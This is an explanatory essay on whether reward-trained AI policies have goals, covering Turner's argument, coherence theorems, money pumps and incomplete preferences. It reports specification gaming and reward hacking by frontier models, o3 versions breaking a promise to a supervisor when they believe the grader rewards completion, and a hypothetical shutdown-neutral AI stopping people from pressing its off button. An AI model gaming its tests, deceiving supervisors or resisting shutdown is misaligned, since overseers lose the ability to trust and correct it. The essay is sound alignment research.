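# Coherence and selection theorems as replies to the view that trained AI policies are only shaped by reward

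## Reward-shaped policies and the optimistic inference

A coherence theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain consistency rules chooses as if it were maximizing a utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A selection theorem shows something that a system must contain if it succeeds at many different tasks, such as information about how its surroundings work.

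Coherence and selection theorems both come up in an AI safety dispute about reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to turn language models into agents that write software or operate a computer. Some people think this training produces useful habits but nothing that deserves to be called a goal. Others cite the theorems to argue that habits good enough to do all that work must amount to something more. The dispute starts from what a single step of training does to a network.

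### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and a training program scores the result with a number called the reward. The program then uses the reward to adjust the system's policy, the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) presents the standard mathematical problem as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Policy-gradient methods approach this problem directly by shifting the weights in whatever direction raises that sum.

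Take a cleaning robot in front of a piece of trash, with two possible actions, "pick up" and "walk past". Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give about the simplest policy there is for such a case. It keeps one preference number $H$ per action and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H(b)}}$$

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The robot happens to pick up the trash, and the training program gives a reward of 1. The update raises the preference for the chosen action by the step size, times the reward, times one minus that action's probability, and lowers the other preference by the same amount. With a step size of 0.4, the preferences become 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of picking up trash rises from 0.50 to about 0.60. A second rewarded pick-up raises it to about 0.67. A reward of −1 on the first try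 would have lowered it to 0.40.

For a neural network the same step goes by the name REINFORCE:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size, $G$ for the reward that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, and $b$ for a baseline, roughly the expected reward. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the sampled action more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as attributing the score to the parameters that produced the action.

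The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier that affects the size and sign of a change to the weights. After two rewarded pick-ups, the toy robot's policy consists entirely of the numbers 0.36 and −0.36, neither of which represents reward. The rule does not require the policy to receive the reward as an input, predict it or store it. Textbooks such as Murphy's say that "the goal of the agent" is to maximize expected reward. This fairly describes the problem engineers want to solve, but the claim that the trained network has that goal needs separate evidence.

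### Turner's argument

The best-known attack on that further claim is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner first defines what he is denying. A "reward optimizer" is a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Because the definition concerns only choices, a policy could meet it without any internal representation of reward.

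Turner's main illustration is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it: the shop is nearby, it's time to take out a wallet, a slice this close to the mouth should be bitten. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had walked in thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry, the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough repetitions they might have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but denies that it happens by default.

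In the machine version, a human presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, such as those that recognize trash and those that move the gripper. Suppose the AI later learns what the button does and could press it itself. Turner asks why it would do so. Pressing would make further pressing more likely, but no past reward has strengthened computations that aim at button presses.

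Some theorems support the opposing view, and Turner responds by examining their premises. Some reinforcement learning procedures provably converge to the best possible policy for a given reward function. If those proofs covered real systems, a large enough reward anywhere in the world would eventually draw the policy to it. Turner's example is a person whose own learning algorithm forces them to cross the world for cocaine. The proofs are correct, but they require conditions that no real system meets, such as thorough exploration. A machine that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself.

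Turner also thinks that reward numbers don't express how good an outcome is. His best evidence is reward shaping, a routine engineering trick that adds bonus rewards to speed up learning. In the form Murphy describes, every state gets a score $\Phi$, and each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. This can change the reward at every step, yet it changes the total only by a constant. Two schedules with very different rewards at each step can therefore favour exactly the same behaviour, which makes it hard to read each number as the worth of a step.

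### How far the argument reaches

In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, long a standard choice for language models. Model-free methods never build an explicit model of the environment. A model-based method, in Murphy's account, first learns what state and reward follow each action, then computes what to do, often by searching ahead. It therefore uses predicted reward to choose its actions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches possible continuations for the moves with the best estimated result, and it would be odd to deny that this search aims at winning.

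The restriction does not answer a second objection, that a model-free method can produce a policy that learns on its own. On a slot machine with two arms where only the left pays, a network without memory trained with REINFORCE learns to pull left. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the arms, it keeps pulling left indefinitely. A network with memory can be trained the same way, but with frequent swaps and with the history of its own payouts as input. After a swap, this network loses a few times and then changes arms, so its policy tracks reward even though its weights are frozen and the training algorithm was model-free.

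The policy in this example receives reward as an input, which most language models do not. A slot machine also offers no task apart from the payout, so nobody can test whether the network would choose reward over the task. The example is still a counterexample to any general rule that a model-free method cannot produce a reward-tracking policy.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he held that an untrained agent was no more likely to start out with thoughts about reward than with thoughts about the colour of the wall, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood what pretraining does. Pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about reward and about AIs that pursue it, so such thoughts may be present when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did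 in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

Turner also objects to a common piece of counter-evidence, "reward hacking", because people use the term for two different behaviors. An AI that overwrites its own scoring function is seeking the score itself. An AI that hard-codes the expected answers to software tests has found an unintended way to score well, but may have no interest in the score. Turner calls this second behavior specification gaming, and it happens often. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), every frontier model tested exploited flaws in its instructions, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least, and reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially raised the rate. A habit of cutting corners that was once rewarded would explain those results as well as a desire for reward.

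Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) get closer to the question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40%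 and 24%.

So at least some policies represent the process that rewards them and act on their beliefs about it, and more training strengthened this tendency. They still may not be reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their paper also cites Turner for the point that a policy can score well without representing reward.

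*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a reason why the effect might grow. In its toy model, a skill specific to one task earns reward on that task, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward on all of them. With enough varied tasks, the general habit comes to dominate even from a very low starting probability, provided that it helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The result depends heavily on these conditions, which nobody has yet measured in a real training run.

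Turner is right that reward is not a policy's goal merely by definition. But his forecast that trained policies will rarely care about reward seems less plausible for language models now than it did in 2022.

### From "not reward" to "nothing"

Some readers draw a much larger conclusion from all this. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. A policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computations led to reward. It does not write reward into the policy as a goal.
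2. So a trained policy need not represent reward or aim at it.
3. What training leaves behind is therefore a set of responses, each tied to the kind of situation in which it once earned reward.
4. So the policy does not aim persistently at any outcome. If the situation changes enough, the pursuit stops.
5. So dangers that depend on persistent pursuit, such as an AI that deceives its trainers for the sake of some long-term end, are unlikely unless somebody builds them in on purpose.

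The optimistic inference is the move from "the policy was shaped by reward and does not aim at reward" to "the policy does not aim persistently at any outcome." Steps 1 and 2 are Turner's and hold with the qualifications above, but step 3 is new. A policy that does not aim at reward might still aim at getting trash into trash cans, and steps 1 and 2 give no reason to think otherwise.

Turner's own essay relies on policies that have aims. He argues that a capable AI would leave the reward button alone partly because it "intelligently" pursues a world in which the trash has been put away, and foresees that pressing the button would turn it into something that no longer pursues this. Such a system has a goal, predicts the effects of its actions and acts to keep its goal. He describes people in the same way, as having learned through reward to care about dogs and now caring about them. In a later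 retrospective, Turner said that he no longer expects networks to be agents in their own right, and that the most important systems will be language models with tools and software built around them. But his argument about reward doesn't depend on this forecast about technology.

Belrose and Pope (2024) go further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They describe a trained AI as a bundle of heuristics triggered by particular contexts, which people may or may not choose to summarize as a goal. They estimate a chance of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming (deceiving one's trainers while planning to gain power) arises spontaneously.

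Most of Belrose and Pope's essay attacks one argument for expecting schemers. The argument is that many possible goals would lead an AI to behave well in training for ulterior reasons and only a few would lead it to do so sincerely, so training will probably produce one of the many. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. The functions that fit those 992 examples but fail on the rest vastly outnumber the correct one, so counting would predict that the network fails on new problems, yet trained networks generalize. Commenters replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler functions, and that such a count does predict generalization but may still favour unwanted goals.

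Even if Belrose and Pope are right in that exchange, they have removed a reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect that policies will have no persistent aims. They also accept that a policy trained on examples of goal pursuit can be usefully described as pursuing a similar goal, and they object mainly to what people assume underlies the behaviour.

### Four claims that the theorems might support

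The appeal to theorems is a reply to step 3. Its proponents hold that a system cannot be very competent in very many situations and still be a collection of unconnected responses. Stated this way, the reply conflates four claims, which the cleaning robot can illustrate.

1. *The system succeeds robustly.* The robot gets the trash into the can from many starting points, and still does so after someone moves the can or shuts a door.
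2. *It behaves as if it were maximizing a utility.* Some assignment of numbers to outcomes exists for which the robot's choices are the ones a maximizer would make, whatever mechanism produces them.
3. *It carries a world model.* The robot contains enough information to predict, approximately, what follows each action in each state.
4. *It represents a goal and acts on it.* Some internal state stands for trash in the can, and the robot uses this state to choose actions that lead there. If an engineer altered the state to stand for trash on the floor, the robot would start putting trash on the floor.

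Any of these can hold without some of the others. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and has a crude representation of a goal in its set point, but it has no model of the weather. A weather simulator has a detailed model but doesn't pursue a goal. A large enough table of situations and responses could behave exactly like a perfect maximizer without containing any representation of a goal.

Coherence theorems concern as-if maximization, and the selection theorems that people cite most in this dispute concern world models. Someone who accepts the optimistic inference could accept both sets of theorems and still deny that the robot has a goal. To refute that position, the theorems have to show either that the robot represents a goal or that it succeeds so robustly that it makes little practical difference whether it does.

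## Coherent preferences and money pumps

The case for as-if maximization starts from the claim that a system isn't very capable if it keeps throwing away things it wants. Several well-known theorems seem to connect avoiding this waste with having a utility function. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens by asking why an AI should care that academics like the formalism of expected utility. Yudkowsky and others answer with an argument that has three premises.

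1. A highly capable system will not pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one to which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better.
2. A system can avoid dominated strategies only if its preferences obey certain axioms.
3. If its preferences obey those axioms, its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function.

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If all three premises hold, a highly capable system behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The argument doesn't depend on how the system works internally, so it would apply to a reward-shaped policy just as it would to a hand-written planner.

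### The axioms and the theorems

The third premise is a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published it in the 1940s. For the cleaning robot, one lottery might be a 90% chance that the trash ends up in the can and a 10% chance that the robot breaks a vase on the way. $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, $X \succ Y$ means that it strictly prefers $X$, and $pX + (1-p)Z$ is the lottery that yields $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise. The theorem assumes four axioms.

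- *Completeness.* For any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- *Independence.* If $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of a third thing into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
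- *Continuity.* If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then the agent prefers some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ to $Y$, and prefers $Y$ to some other mixture of them. No outcome is so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a function $u$ from outcomes $\omega$ to numbers such that, for all lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_\omega L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ \geq\ \sum_\omega M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

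Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that $u$ is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale. Conversely, anything that maximizes expected utility obeys the four axioms.

We can construct the robot's utilities by assigning 1 to "trash in the can" and 0 to "broken vase". The robot ranks "trash still on the floor" between the two. Completeness and continuity guarantee that there is some probability at which the robot is indifferent between leaving the trash on the floor for certain and taking a gamble that puts it in the can with that probability and otherwise breaks the vase. If that probability is 0.95, then "floor" has a utility of 0.95. Independence then lets us replace "floor" with this gamble wherever it appears. An even chance of floor or vase becomes a 47.5% chance of the can and a 52.5% chance of the vase, so the robot prefers it to a lottery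 with a 40% chance of the can and a 60% chance of the vase.

This proof does not involve trades, losses or competition. It applies equally to an agent that nobody will ever try to cheat, so the second premise needs other support.

The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities from an agent's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given, as with dice. Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. If its preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, the theorem yields both a utility function and a probability function. A robot that obeys the axioms but has no odds to work with will therefore still act as if it had an opinion about where the can is. But the agent must rank a vast set of acts, including many that it will never face. Completeness is again one of the axioms, and the theorem does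 not involve dominated strategies.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern them. Suppose the can is on the robot's left or right, and the robot can't tell which. Going to the side with the can earns 10, going to the other side earns 0, and waiting for a human earns 4 either way. Tossing a coin between left and right earns 5 on average wherever the can is, so it dominates waiting. Waiting is also a mistake whatever probability the robot gives to "left", because one of the two directions has an expected payoff of at least 5. If waiting earned 6, no strategy would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a robot that thinks the two sides equally likely.

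Wald proved that, under suitable conditions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected payoff for some probability distribution that gives every possible situation a nonzero probability. This result comes closest to what the second premise needs. But the theorem assumes the payoffs and derives only the probabilities. An agent with numerical payoffs already has complete and transitive preferences over outcomes, so the theorem can't show that a capable system must have them.

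### Pumping a cycle

Defenders of the second premise therefore rely on money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all.

Suppose an agent owns a plum and $1.00. It prefers a pear to a plum, a fig to a pear and a plum to a fig, in each case by more than a penny. A trader offers a pear for the plum and a penny, then a fig for the pear and a penny, then a plum for the fig and a penny. The agent accepts every time and ends up with a plum and $0.97. After 33 rounds it has a plum and one cent. The cycle disappears if we treat a plum at noon and a plum at one o'clock as different goods, but if we can always redescribe goods this way, the claim that an agent acts as if it maximizes utility may become trivial.

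The simple pump only works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the agent knows that the trader will make exactly three offers, it can reason backwards. It would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with a plum and three cents less. It would rather keep the pear, so it stops after one trade, having paid one cent for something it prefers to the plum it started with.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, repairs the pump by putting the payment first. The trader begins by offering to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap its plum for a fig at no charge, and if the agent refuses that too, to swap the plum for a pear. The agent would accept the pear at the last offer, so at the middle offer it is choosing between a fig and a pear, and it would take the fig. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between a plum minus a penny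 and a fig, and it pays the penny. It knew from the start that it could keep the plum for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a long enough series of offers, the agent loses over a million dollars in the same way, provided that its preferences among the fruits don't change as it gets poorer.

An agent that reasons this way stops at the first offer, so Gustafsson doesn't have to assume that it would keep trusting its own judgement after making a mistake. That assumption is a weak point in some older money pumps.

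### Which axioms have a pump

A similar money pump works against agents that violate independence. Gustafsson describes an agent that prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The agent starts with the one-in-three chance of $3 million, split into two stages. It has a two-in-three chance of getting to toss a coin for $3 million, and otherwise it gets nothing. A trader offers not to interfere if the agent pays a dollar. If the agent refuses and reaches the coin toss, the trader will offer it $1 million in place of the toss, and the agent knows it would accept. Refusing therefore amounts to holding a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The agent likes that less than its present gamble minus a dollar, so it pays the dollar to keep a gamble it already had.

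Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses a case that is only almost a money pump. Imagine an agent that prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the sake of the second bar. It will pay a fixed penny to remove a risk of death, whether one in ten or one in a trillion. The penny buys a lower risk of death, so the agent suffers no sure loss, though the trade looks terrible. Giving up continuity makes little difference to the dispute about AI. An agent that violates only this axiom behaves as if it had a ranked list of utility functions and consulted the lower ones only to break ties, and it can pursue its first priority as persistently as any ordinary maximizer.

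Completeness matters much more. Gustafsson assumes it when arguing for full transitivity and for the version of independence that the theorem requires. Without it, money pumps still rule out cycles like the one in the fruit example and support a weaker form of independence, but these results aren't enough to yield a utility function.

### Incomplete preferences

Completeness rules out what philosophers call preferential gaps, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a piano and a canoe. If it is indifferent, adding $10 to the piano will make it prefer the piano. If it can't compare them, it will still have no preference between the canoe and the piano with $10, although it prefers the piano with $10 to the piano alone. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives the standard defence of completeness as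 "people, in the end, make choices", but lists Savage himself among the theorists who denied that rationality requires it.

The agent owns the piano with $10 (A+), and a trader offers the canoe (B) for it. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers the piano alone (A) for the canoe, and again the agent may accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the piano but without the $10, which it could have kept by refusing both.

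This pump is weaker than the one with the fruit because the agent may also refuse at either step. If it stops at the canoe, the trader has merely exchanged a canoe for a piano. Gustafsson also thinks that a careful agent would refuse the first swap, since it could lead to something worse than A+ and couldn't lead to anything better. But a more elaborate pump turns this caution against the agent. Suppose that it owns the piano and $20, and that a trader will make up to four offers, leaving as soon as it accepts one:

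1. pay $10 and keep the rest,
2. pay $20 and keep the piano,
3. swap everything for the canoe and $10,
4. swap everything for the canoe alone.

The agent can't compare any bundle that includes the piano with any that includes the canoe, so it might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the canoe alone, which is worse than the canoe and $10, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the canoe and $10. Because it is cautious, it would accept. The second offer is then a choice between the piano alone and the canoe with $10, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with the piano alone, which is worse than the piano with $10, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the piano with $10. So it pays the $10 immediately, although refusing all four offers would have let it keep the piano and the full $20.

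### Remembering what one turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has proposed using preferential gaps to build AIs that don't resist shutdown, thinks the second premise fails here. Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers usually cite and found none showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern domination, and Wald's assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments do concern domination, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on debatable assumptions about how agents choose.

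Thornley rejects the assumption that an agent takes no account of what it has already turned down. Thornley's agent instead follows a rule never to choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. An agent that gave up A+ for the canoe will then refuse to trade the canoe for A. In the longer pump, an agent that has refused the piano with $10 won't later choose the piano alone, and likewise for the canoe. Under this rule, refusing the first offer leads either to the piano with $20 or to the canoe with $10. Neither is worse than the piano with $10, so the agent has no reason to pay.

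The rule never makes the agent act against a strict preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can see which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has given up A+, the rule now forbids A, and the agent strictly prefers A to B, the only other option. Since the agent strictly prefers A+ to A, it must also prefer A+ to B. Both remaining options are then worse than A+, and an agent that saw this coming wouldn't have given up A+.

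Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the idea into a precise procedure. At each step, the agent follows any acceptable plan still open to it that wasn't worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even when chance events occur between its choices. The proof requires only that the agent's preferences have no cycles containing a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

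Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind on the grounds that once A+ is gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it gives no reason to prefer one remaining option to another. This may be right as an account of rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction about capable systems, and it depends on the claim that such systems can't avoid losses without complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows Thornley's rule does avoid them, whether or not it has a good reason to follow the rule.

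Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that when an agent can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent won't object. He argued that this point and Wald's theorem together give a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that his rule gives the agent grounds to object. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which avoids dominated strategies only because it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future powerfully, avoids dominated strategies and still doesn't look like a maximizer.

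A simple candidate is an agent that collects apples and bananas, and prefers one basket to another only if it contains at least as much of each fruit and more of one. It picks at random between five apples and five bananas, and also between six apples and five bananas. A maximizer that valued every extra apple and was indifferent in the first case would always take the apples in the second. If the agent also follows Thornley's rule, no series of trades it can foresee will leave it with a basket it likes less than the one it started with, and unlike a rock, it can be arbitrarily good at acquiring fruit.

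This agent gives little support to the optimistic inference either, because it obviously wants fruit. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that, without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The agent prefers one option to another when every expected utility in the set ranks it higher. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains that the gaps in the agent's preferences come from differences between these rankings. So an agent with incomplete preferences of this kind still has aims, but it has several and can't always trade them off against each other.

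Incompleteness does have a strange consequence under risk. Suppose the fruit collector has a set of utilities that weigh apples against bananas in various proportions. A coin toss will give it either three apples in exchange for one banana, or three bananas in exchange for one apple. It prefers neither exchange to keeping what it has. But on average it gains one apple and one banana, so the toss has a higher expected value on every utility in the set, and the collector therefore prefers the toss to keeping what it has. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contains proofs that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, an agent must give up either independence or the plausible principle that forbids such a preference. This counts against incomplete preferences as an ideal of rationality. But the agent doesn't suffer a sure loss, so the result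 doesn't rescue the second premise.

### Whether the rule completes the preferences

Another objection is that the rule works by filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. After the agent has traded the piano and $10 for the canoe, it will refuse the piano alone no matter how often the trader offers it, so an observer would conclude that it prefers the canoe. After enough trades, the agent might have filled all its gaps this way and become an ordinary maximizer.

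Thornley's response depends partly on what "prefers" means. If it means "reliably chooses", then adopting the rule may amount to forming a new preference. Even so, an agent that closes gaps in its preferences one at a time, when a choice forces it to, differs from an agent that must have closed them all in advance.

Petersen calls the worry trammelling and tries to bound it. A mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water may start walking towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay, and tomorrow it might walk to the water. Petersen concedes that some gaps do close when the agent meets options that it hadn't foreseen. If it has turned down a piano with $10 and then unexpectedly faces a choice between a piano and a canoe, the rule forces it to take the canoe. But this process is limited by the number of classes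 that the options fall into, where the agent can compare any two options within a class and none across classes, as with pianos and canoes that come with various sums of money. However many choices the agent faces, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

Petersen was partly answering *Why Not Subagents?*, in which John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that preferential gaps lead agents into dominated strategies. In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the proof moves the trammelling to the start instead of preventing it. The agent first picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This could be disastrous for the shutdown proposal. An AI with no preference about whether people press its off button might happen to pick a plan in which nobody presses it, and then stop anyone who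 tried to press it.

Wentworth also described such an AI as a committee of two, with one member that cares about worlds where someone presses the button and another that cares about worlds where nobody does. The two members could agree to have the button pressed when that would benefit the first a lot, and to prevent it when that would benefit the second a lot. Petersen replied that an agent with gaps isn't literally a committee, that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions against interfering with the button, and that the same agent might choose differently if given the same options again. They narrowed their disagreement to whether a capable agent's behavior would still show gaps, which Petersen hadn't yet worked out for an agent that meets all of Thornley's conditions.

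On this point, Thornley and Petersen seem to need only one exception to the axioms, and they have one. An agent can avoid sure losses and still choose, across new occasions, in a way no maximizer would. But both sides describe an agent that compares whole plans, keeps track of what it has turned down and carries out its plan. Such an agent is rather different from a set of responses that each depend on the current situation.

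### Whether training removes exploitable preferences

Even where a money pump exists, a real system may never encounter it. This doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument, because he counts preferences as irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation, however unlikely, and he says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful. For a forecast about AI, though, the situation has to arise, in training or afterwards, and something has to change the system when it does.

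Levine suggests that competition may, over time, select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing an objective. Tarsney (2025) doubts that optimization would eliminate all agents that don't maximize expected utility, citing Thornley and another philosopher, Adam Bales. Tarsney's own results about power-seeking, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assume an expected utility maximizer, but Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption.

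Bales thinks that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. People who take advantage of others usually lie to them, threaten them or know more than they do, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect against any of that. Some successful institutions even have cyclic preferences. If one member of a company board ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many boards decide by majority vote even though companies compete fiercely.

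Immunity to money pumps also has drawbacks. The effort spent making a system's preferences consistent could instead go into making it better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly also takes far too much computation in any realistic world. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that an agent can obey the axioms with little computation if it gives up on doing even approximately well by its original utility function, but hardly anyone would call such an agent competent.

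Bales also sees a difficulty with expecting a very capable AI to notice its own cycles and remove them. If the agent with the fruit designs a successor that keeps two of its preferences and reverses the third, so that the successor prefers a plum to a pear, the successor will pay to exchange pears for plums. The original agent would regard this as paying to make things worse. Bales concludes that optimization will probably push AI systems towards avoiding exploitation, most strongly in the situations they meet most often, without making them completely immune to it.

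The way reinforcement learning works supports this weaker conclusion. A policy-gradient update uses only the rewards from episodes that the policy has gone through. If a coding agent keeps converting a file from tabs to spaces and back until its time runs out, it fails the task, and training makes this behaviour less likely. But suppose the agent would choose a short fix over a well-documented one, a well-documented fix over a fast one, and a fast fix over a short one. If no episode includes more than one of these choices, the cycle may not reduce the agent's reward.

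Another difference is that a money pump takes away something the agent itself values, whereas training updates respond to lost reward. If Turner is right that policies can come to care about things other than reward, a policy could lose those things in every episode, and training would not correct these losses as long as the policy scored well.

Training may favor completeness more than the other axioms, though not through money pumps. Reward is a single number, so the rewards of any two results in training can always be compared. If a policy picks at random between a high-reward result and a low-reward one, the updates will push it towards the high-reward one. Human feedback works similarly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes current alignment methods because people comparing a model's answers generally have to pick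 one and can't report that two are incomparable. But this pressure produces agreement with the reward only on the kinds of choices that training included.

After release, an agent that shops or negotiates for its users will meet traders who look for such weaknesses, and its developers will have commercial reasons to fix the ones that cost money. But they can only fix the ones somebody finds, and how many preference cycles today's language models still have is an empirical question.

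## When as-if maximization says something

Suppose the coherence argument succeeds completely, and training produces only policies whose choices obey all four axioms. Each policy then behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that behaving this way doesn't require a policy to do anything in particular. If it did require a policy to keep pursuing some outcome when its circumstances changed, that would count against the optimistic inference.

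### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah's argument is a recipe for describing any policy as a maximizer. Write $h$ for the history so far, meaning everything the system has observed and done, and $a$ for its next action. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and add up the results over time. The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most that anything can earn.

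Shah applies this to a robot that only twitches, for example because a random number generator drives its motors. Over five seconds it jerks left, left, right, left, right. A utility function that gives one point for each of those jerks at its own moment gives the robot five points, and any other sequence would score four or fewer. If the robot breaks down in the sixth second, we can add a point for that too. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply, but this one doesn't like twitching and will let anybody unplug it.

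The recipe has to be changed so that the utility awards no more points after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise, a different policy could score higher. Suppose the original policy walks the robot off a staircase at step 3 of 10, which ends the episode with three points. A policy that copied it for two steps, refused the stairs and then went back to copying would collect nine.

None of this conflicts with the axioms, because they restrict preferences among outcomes without fixing what counts as an outcome. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) describes an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, the agent has cyclic preferences and has wasted $150, but if they are whole histories, it may just like round trips, as tourists do.

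Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI systems, but that the evidence for this has to come from facts about how people build AI. As for the optimistic inference, the recipe also covers a bundle of unconnected responses, because such a bundle is a policy like any other. Someone who thinks training produces such bundles can therefore accept that they all maximize expected utility without changing their view.

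### When only the end counts

The most direct way to give the description content is to say in advance what the utility may depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) let it depend only on the state of the world at some final time. In their setting, the policy always has access to the current state, and each action has exactly one result.

Suppose a policy sometimes picks final state A over final state B and sometimes B over A, when both are available each time. If the policy is optimal, A and B must be equally valuable. The theorem extends this reasoning to all the final states. A policy is optimal only for trivial values, which make every final state equally good, exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

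Suppose the cleaning robot has one move left and can use it to put the trash on the floor, on a shelf or in the can, wherever the trash is now. A robot that always twitches on the spot instead leaves the trash where it is. Leaving trash on the floor maximizes utility only if the floor is worth at least as much as the can, and leaving it in the can does so only if the can is worth at least as much as the floor. The same reasoning applies to the shelf, so the robot can only be maximizing the trivial utility function, which values all three places equally.

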